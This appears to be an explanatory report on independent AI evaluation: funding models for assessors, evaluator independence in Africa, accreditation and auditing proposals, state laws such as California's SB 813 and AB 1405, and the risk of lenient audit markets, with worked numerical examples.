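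Apollo reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for "mission directors". They must be independent of the company and its funders, and their mandate is to put Apollo's mission first. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts about AI.

Mission directors hold one of three votes now and would hold two of six later, so they are a minority either way. Unless Apollo's rules give them a veto, they could be outvoted on whether to publish a report that might drive away a customer. Apollo said it was still working on other governance measures. The strongest measure would be a rule that only the research team decides whether to publish, with the mission directors hearing any appeal.

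Apollo also plans to sell safety tools to companies at the frontier of AI agents, some of which it may also evaluate. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), Koivula and Tlaie warn about this kind of conflict of interest. Their example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions consulting for Enron while auditing its accounts, and failed to expose the fraud that destroyed Enron. An evaluator with a product business should publish how much each developer pays it and avoid testing its own products.

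### A pooled fund for assessments

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the 2025 spending levels they used, $19 billion to $100 billion, each would pay about $10 million to $50 million a year. They compare this with what large American companies pay for financial audits.

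If five companies each spent $50 billion, the fund would receive $125 million, enough for more than 300 evaluations at the price above. The evaluators would run out of experienced staff long before they ran out of money, so the fund should also pay for training and supervision, even though those costs aren't part of any single evaluation.

The plan has a precedent in Germany. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the inspection bodies that now check cars and medical devices. The boiler owners wanted insurance as well as safety, so they had a strong reason to keep paying. AI companies may have less reason, because insurers and courts have not yet settled who will pay for harm caused by AI.

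An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would move assessors to a different company after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference. These rules would remove the most direct pressure on assessors, since a company could no longer end their contracts for publishing unfavorable findings.

The companies could still end the scheme if payments were voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, but an industry body should not choose who runs it. A law requiring the payments would make the income more secure. The law should also define which spending counts, because each company could otherwise reduce its contribution by classifying data centres as general cloud computing.

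The fund would not guarantee access either. A company could pay its share and still refuse to let a particular assessor see its model. The proposed requirement that assessors have a track record could also keep new groups out. The fund could set aside some money for new groups to test downloadable models, which would let them build a track record without any developer's consent.

### Taking part without control

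New groups outside wealthy countries often join tests that others fund and organise. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied how much control they gain by doing so. Their framework has four parts:

- **Power** includes design authority, which is control over what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing, data, money and model access.
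- **Access** covers the conditions for using those resources, such as who qualifies, how long access lasts and whether the evaluator runs the models itself.
- **Adequacy** concerns whether the test is rigorous enough and fits the place where people will use the system.
- **Independence** is the ability to choose a subject, run the test, publish the result and continue without needing approval from the people who supply the resources.

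Adan and colleagues looked at more than 200 candidate sources on evaluation in Africa between November 2022 and December 2025, and 12 projects met their criteria. They sorted the projects by who held each kind of authority. The fourth arrangement in this table appeared only in their separate study of international tests.

| Arrangement | Who designs the test | Who controls the resources | Projects | Example |
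|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, or both sides | Others | 4 | African hospitals supplied scans for a study that researchers in Spain designed and ran |
| Dependent innovation | African team | Others, or no resources used | 5 | IrokoBench tested models in 17 African languages using five short-term sources of support |
| Constrained independence | African team | African team, fully or partly | 3 | Sunbird AI in Uganda tested speech recognition with a foundation grant |
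| Execution without design | Others | The institution running the test | 0 | The EU AI Office ran cybersecurity tests in an international exercise |

Only two projects reached a high level of independence. One, by Sunbird AI, used about 20 hours on advanced processors. That comes to $80 at an assumed $4 an hour, although staff and data cost much more. In the other, SAfriSenti, South African universities labelled more than 115,000 tweets in five languages. They used volunteers, their own computers and paid cloud services, with no outside funding.

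The African hospitals in the study had no part in the analysis because they lacked the expertise and the authority. The study ran on a single consumer graphics card, so donating a better computer to each hospital would not have changed that.

These projects cost much less than testing whether an agent can carry out a cyberattack, and none involved access to an unreleased model. Their results show that a local team can run a useful test on a small budget, but not that the same budget would be enough to test the most dangerous abilities of the leading models.

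Adan and colleagues acknowledge that part of the link between resources and independence follows from their definitions. They count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, so a team without its own resources can hardly score highly. Their more informative finding is that no team achieved more than partial independence through design authority alone. They also treat a grant as a resource the evaluator controls, because the donor cannot normally withdraw it before it ends. Someone who counted the risk that a grant won't be renewed would rate Sunbird AI as less independent.

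### Kenya's part in the international tests

Adan and colleagues checked whether scarcity in Africa explained the pattern by also studying three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. Most of the network's ten members are from wealthy countries. Singapore and the UK helped lead all three tests, and the lead institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools.

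Kenya, the only African member, had a larger recorded role in each successive exercise. In the February 2025 exercise, Singapore tested two models in ten languages, and Kenyan staff checked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In July, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. Kenyan staff are co-authors of both reports, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in either exercise.

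Canada had a similar role and also has no recorded model runs, so national income cannot fully explain the division. It is unclear from the reports whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles, perhaps to specialise in languages, or had no better option. The reports may also omit work that smaller participants did.

Control over scoring can greatly affect the result. In the July exercise, the AI systems' scores differed from people's in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the system. The differences were usually largest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful, and the automated scorer mislabels 20% of the harmful answers and 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 answers, it will flag 8 of the 10 harmful ones and 18 of the 90 harmless ones, so the reported rate will be 26%. Kenyan staff could notice such errors, but if Singapore controls the scorer, they have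 to ask Singapore to correct it.

Commercial support programmes do not solve this problem. Adan and colleagues found that none of the programmes used by the African projects offered long-term access that renewed automatically. The commercial programmes also did not disclose their rules on what researchers could publish. Prices in dollars add exchange-rate risk, and text in African languages often takes more tokens than English. If it takes twice as many, the same test costs about twice as much in model use.

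### What a partner needs to repeat a test alone

Kenya helped with two tests, but the public records do not show that it could repeat either one. A partnership that aims to build a new evaluator should transfer all of the following:

| What to transfer | What the new institution can do with it |
|---|---|
| Its own model account and a multi-year budget for using it | Run the test when a new model appears, without asking the lead |
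| Tasks, answer keys and the exact harness | Reproduce the old result and find out why a new one differs |
| Scoring rules, the automated scorer and permission to change both | Correct errors in its own language |
| Human baseline records, including failures | Interpret scores without paying people to repeat the work |
| Transcripts and the original calculations | Train new staff on real mistakes |
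| Written rights to reuse the materials and publish separately | Continue if the partnership ends or the partners disagree |
| Experience of leading one part of the test, including its scoring | Make design decisions in the next test |

Adan and colleagues recommend several of these, including direct access to models, multi-year terms and leadership of at least one part of each test. The lead institute may have good reasons to protect some materials, and it can require the new institution to keep hidden tasks confidential and follow the same security rules. But it should not be able to withdraw the tasks because it dislikes a finding.

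Transferring finished work also makes the next test much cheaper. If the new institution repeats the 30-task evaluation budgeted earlier, it needs about eight weeks of junior staff time and one week of senior staff time, which cost $40,000 at the same rates. The 150 scored runs cost $7,200, and computing, security and review might add $14,000. The total is $61,200, about a sixth of the original cost, because the institution does not have to write the tasks or pay for new baselines.

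The partners should rehearse the transfer before the original grant ends. The new institution chooses a released model, runs the test from its own account, scores the results and writes a report while the lead's staff only observe. Each time it has to ask for a password, a missing file or permission, the partners add that item to the transfer. The lead then runs the same test separately. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the two teams can look for the cause while people who built the original test are still available.

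## Checking competence and the quality of the work

An institution that can run a test on its own still has to show clients, regulators or funders that it runs the test well. They can examine the people who do the work, the organisation that employs them, or the reports they produce.

### People, organisations and reports

| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying a person | She can design a test, find its faults and interpret the result under examination | Careless work when a deadline is close |
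| Accrediting an organisation | It has qualified staff, security and rules on conflicts of interest for a stated kind of work | A poor report from a generally good organisation |
| Reviewing a report | The evidence supports the conclusions | Evidence the reviewer cannot see, and the quality of the next report |

A developer that wants an outside test for biological risks should use more than one of these checks. It could ask which staff will do the work, then pay an independent biologist to read one of the evaluator's earlier reports.

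Reviewers can use some published criteria. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report evaluation results, starting with chemical and biological benchmarks. Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks evaluators to state why they developed a test, which risks it covers and in which contexts the results apply. A complete report can still describe a bad test, so a reviewer with access to the records should also repeat a little of the work, for example by solving two of the tasks and rescoring 20 transcripts.

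In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write that the criteria and institutions needed to certify or accredit AI evaluators do not exist yet. They suggest copying the proficiency tests that forensic laboratories use. Where possible, testers would hide these among an evaluator's ordinary cases, so that the results reflect how the evaluator normally works.

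An examiner would learn little from one or two such tests. An evaluator who misses a planted fault 30% of the time will pass three tests in a row 34% of the time, and an examiner would need nine tests to bring that chance below 5%. The certificate should also expire, since methods change quickly. Kalkar and colleagues point to a privacy credential that holders must renew every two years.

### The "Frontier AI Auditing" proposal

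*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller system, in which auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against standards. Auditors would therefore need to examine the company as well as test its models.

One proposal is an accreditation programme with several tiers. The foundational tier would cover knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then add specialist endorsements in subjects such as capability evaluation, alignment, cybersecurity or biosecurity. An auditor endorsed only in cybersecurity would still need a colleague endorsed in biosecurity to judge a laboratory protocol. Organisations could earn accreditation based on their certified staff and quality controls.

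People without accreditation could still work on audits in limited roles, such as technical analysis. Brundage and colleagues see this as a way to train newcomers, and they want to offer extra training to academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills. Starting newcomers in limited roles is sensible, provided enough accredited people have time to check their work.

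An "auditor of auditors" would oversee the system by setting standards, inspecting auditors' work, fining auditors for serious violations and withdrawing accreditation. Brundage and colleagues model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US body that inspects the auditors of listed companies.

Such a body could fall under the influence of the industry or a government. The proposed safeguards are varied funding, public rules on conflicts of interest, and a board with many members from outside both AI and auditing. Several governments could appoint and remove board members, so that no single one controls the body. Individual auditors would disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving between developer and audit jobs.

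The board may be hard to fill. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. They cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, that shared social circles and similar views of AI risk could produce a "monoculture". Outsiders would be more independent, but at first they would need insiders to explain the technical work.

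Brundage and colleagues also define four assurance levels, which show how much an audit relied on the developer's own claims. Level 1 matches the best current practice. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires auditors to see more confidential information and examine more of the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, so a favourable conclusion at level 1 is much weaker evidence than the same conclusion at level 4.

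Many of the people listed on *Frontier AI Auditing* work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that could be hired to do such audits. They do not necessarily endorse every recommendation in it.

### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 (December 2025) is less ambitious and already in use. It sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, it covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, limits on access and constraints on publication.

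| Subject | What a reader should be able to find out | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who did the evaluation | The reader can look for ties to the developer |
| Scope | Which systems and risks the evaluators examined | A test of hacking ability is no evidence about biology |
| Access limits | What the evaluators could use, and for how long | A weak result may be due to a four-day window |
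| Publication constraints | Whether the developer could approve or remove anything | Missing evidence may explain a mild conclusion |

Kalkar and colleagues endorse AEF-1's rule that people should not evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member directly owns shares in it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators working inside developers could also have to disclose relevant professional and personal conflicts of interest.

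AEF-1 mainly helps readers judge an evaluator's independence. An incompetent evaluator could meet all its conditions by honestly disclosing the circumstances of a badly designed test. Adan and colleagues also found that the standard fitted some cases imperfectly when they used it to study African projects, because its designers wrote it for outsiders testing a developer's system.

### What California requires

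California enacted two laws on AI evaluators in September 2026. SB 813 lets organisations apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for the status of "independent verification organization", for which they must demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods" for evaluation. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) says that SB 813's organisations assess AI systems for safety and risk, while AB 1405's auditors assess whether systems comply with state law.

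| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Organisations that want the state's designation | AI auditors |
| Main requirement | Demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods | Register with the state and meet standards of independence, transparency and integrity |
| Deadline, according to Kalkar and colleagues | Designation by 2028 | Registration by 2029 |

SB 813 does not require any developer to obtain an evaluation. Clients should not treat registration under AB 1405 as proof of technical skill, since an honest and independent auditor may still be bad at testing models.

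Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered state agencies to move faster. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the agency must publish its application requirements and criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, and finish key work on the registry by 1 December 2027. Until the criteria appear, a group cannot know how much evidence of expertise the state will require.

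On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations from a group of four experts. They want the state to set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they also want the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. The group asked California to consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own.

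These are recommendations, and from 7 December legislators could introduce bills to carry them out. One of them, a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, could work against the others. The surcharge would fund a public computing service, but if it is a percentage of the fee, it would give companies another reason to prefer a cheap audit.

Illinois has the opposite gap. It requires annual audits by "competent" and "financially independent" auditors, but Kalkar and colleagues found that the law names no authority to decide who qualifies. A developer there might cite a Californian designation as evidence that its auditor is competent.

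### The case for standards

Outsiders cannot check an evaluation that rests on confidential evidence, so they need a reason to trust the evaluators who saw it. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that the signatories want companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest.

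Standards could also create a clearer career path. A respected certificate could help an experienced auditor or biologist who is new to the field and has no reference from someone employers trust. Kalkar and colleagues also propose making an organisation's official status depend on having certified staff, which would give employers a reason to pay for training.

But the credential has to be hard to earn without the skills. If certified applicants fail employers' work tests as often as uncertified ones, employers will ignore the certificate and applicants will have wasted their money on it.

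### Whether auditors would compete to be lenient

Keller Scholl (2026) argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a market in audits would reward the wrong firms. He criticises proposals in which the government sets safety standards and licenses auditors, and developers that opt in receive some protection from liability. Gillian Hadfield, one of California's four experts, developed an early version of these proposals with Jack Clark of Anthropic.

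Scholl compares these auditors with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans and paid an agency to rate each package. If one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to another. Government certification did not stop the agencies from rating risky packages as safe. An agency that refused would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened a firm's survival.

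The same calculation could apply to AI auditors. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000. Suppose an auditor earns an extra $500,000 a year for ten years by being lenient, then faces a 50% chance of a $745,000 fine. The auditor gains $5 million and expects to pay about $370,000 in fines. The fine would have to exceed $10 million to make leniency unprofitable.

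Customers might not correct this. People who buy buildings want strict fire codes because they could die in a fire. But some buyers of AI might prefer a lightly audited product with more features, since other people would bear much of the harm from a serious failure.

Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping around, but Scholl thinks it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the auditors' methods. If every auditor gets the same share of the work, none gains by inventing a better test.

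Kalkar and colleagues propose avoiding this dilemma with a compulsory version of the pooled fund described earlier. Its administrator would choose auditors for their expertise and the quality of their past work, and compare prices only among bids that met its technical requirements. Auditors would still compete for work, but they would have to impress reviewers instead of developers. Developers could object to an auditor that had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but could not choose its replacement.

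The penalties would also come sooner. An oversight body would review a random sample of evaluations, as well as those that were especially important or had attracted credible complaints. It would accept each one, accept it with corrections or find it materially deficient. Auditors would have to redo unsupported work at their own expense, and those with serious or repeated failures would receive no new assignments.

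If the body reviewed one report in five, chosen at random, an auditor that wrote five lenient reports a year would have about a 67% chance of having at least one reviewed that year. This is a good answer to Scholl's point about delay, provided the reviewers can recognise leniency, which may be hard if the field has not agreed what a thorough test looks like.

Brundage and colleagues disagree with Scholl's emphasis on penalties. They worry that auditors, who have much less money than developers, would refuse to examine the most dangerous systems for fear of lawsuits. They want a safe harbour for auditors who follow established best practice. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 goes further and would protect licensed auditors from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. The main penalty for a careless auditor would then be losing its licence.

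Scholl's criticism is strongest when developers choose their auditors and gain legal protection by passing the audit. Connecticut's pilot scheme has some of this risk, because a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. A state could remove much of the problem by assigning the auditors itself, but it would have to keep politics out of the assignments. Scholl doubts that licensed auditors can keep facts separate from politics, and points out that vaccines are still politically disputed despite strong evidence that they are safe.

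Compulsory audits can also encourage box-ticking. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law.

### Newcomers and immature methods

Accreditation costs small groups the most per evaluation. If it costs $50,000 a year in fees and paperwork, a group that completes two evaluations a year has to add $25,000 to the price of each, while one that completes 20 adds $2,500. A new group would find it even harder to meet rules that require a long record of past work.

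Kalkar and colleagues would let a small organisation meet some requirements with written protocols and conflict declarations instead of a compliance department. An organisation could qualify for one kind of work, such as testing AI tutors in classrooms, without proving it can test hacking. Several groups could also apply together, as long as one of them remained accountable. The fund would set aside money for new entrants.

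Standards can also preserve bad methods. A rule that required SWE-bench Verified would have kept evaluators using it after OpenAI abandoned it. Brundage and colleagues recommend keeping an audit's goals fixed and letting its methods change. An Ohio bill would similarly let the state revoke an auditor's licence if the auditor's methods become obsolete.

Kalkar and colleagues propose sorting the questions an evaluator might face by whether current methods can answer them reliably. Evaluators would have to say when no validated method exists. They could also report "insufficient evidence" as a result, which would stop developers from passing by withholding information.

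Findings can go out of date even when the method is sound. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore limit each finding to a particular version and use of a system.

The paper also calls for verification to cover everyday harms and businesses that use AI, as well as catastrophic risks at leading AI developers. This would create work for a wider range of evaluators, but would stretch a small workforce further. The paper comes from people at the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, Humane Intelligence and other organisations that could benefit from a larger market for evaluation.

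### Measuring successful expansion

Brundage and colleagues want funders to pay for regular public reports on how much audit capacity exists, whether assessments meet AEF-1, and whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. A funder of training needs similar measures, because it cannot tell from the number of graduates how much good evaluation work they do.

| Measure | How it can mislead | How to make it more reliable |
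|---|---|---|
| Evaluations completed | A group can choose easy tests or split one evaluation into three | Count only work that passes outside review, and record its size |
| Errors found on review | A higher number may mean worse work or better reviewers | Use the same reviewers and plant known errors |
| Agreement between independent teams | Both teams may share a faulty method, or agree by chance | Use teams with different training and software, and adjust for chance |
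| Decisions changed | A sound test may confirm the existing plan, and a bad one may change it for the worse | Record the planned decision before the test, then ask what evidence changed it |
| Evaluators able to supervise others | A programme can lower its standard or count people who never supervise | Count people who have supervised a project that passed review |

Editors can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones reviewers missed. Suppose an editor plants ten errors in a set of draft reports, and the reviewers find seven of them along with 14 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there are probably about 20 real errors, about six of which the reviewers missed. Real errors are often harder to spot, so the true number may be higher. The editor must remove the planted errors before publication.

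Measuring agreement takes a lot of work because a second team has to repeat much of the evaluation. Some researchers resolve disagreements through discussion instead. Adan and colleagues rated the African projects by consensus among three coders and did not publish agreement statistics, so readers cannot tell how often the coders initially disagreed. Teams should record their separate conclusions before discussing them.

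Funders should not pay evaluators for each error they find or each decision they change. Kalkar and colleagues warn that paying more for discovering more failures would reward evaluators for exaggerating problems.

### A scorecard for one year

A hypothetical fellowship trains people by having them work on real evaluations. It doubled its intake this year, and outside reviewers checked every evaluation from this year and last. An evaluation counts as usable if the reviewers found no serious error in it.

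| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 20 | 40 |
| Spending | $2.0 million | $3.2 million |
| Senior staff time | 1,600 hours | 1,600 hours |
| Evaluations completed | 10 | 16 |
| Evaluations with serious errors | 2 | 8 |
| Usable evaluations | 8 | 8 |
| Second team reached the same conclusion | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Decisions changed | 3 | 3 |
| New evaluators able to supervise | 3 | 1 |

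The fellowship produced no more usable evaluations than before, and the cost of each rose from $250,000 to $400,000. Yet it could truthfully tell its donors that it had twice as many graduates, completed 60% more evaluations and cut its cost per graduate from $100,000 to $80,000.

A shortage of senior time is a likely cause. Senior staff spent 160 hours per evaluation last year and 100 this year, so they had less time to catch mistakes and teach fellows to supervise. But the numbers are small, and there are other possible explanations, including chance. If the underlying error rate had stayed the same, a difference at least as large as that between 2 in 10 and 8 in 16 would still occur about 22% of the time. The change in agreement, from five of six to four of six, is far too small to interpret.

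The reviewers may also have become stricter, or the fellows may have attempted harder tests. The funder could have the reviewers regrade several reports from each year with the dates removed, and compare how hard the tests were. It should also check what graduates do over the following year, because some may produce good work for other employers.

If the problem is a lack of senior time, restoring it to 160 hours for each of the 16 evaluations would take another 960 hours and cost $192,000 at $200 an hour. If the share of evaluations with serious errors then fell back to 20%, the fellowship would produce about 13 usable evaluations at roughly $265,000 each. If the fellowship cannot find anyone to provide those hours, it should admit fewer fellows next year.
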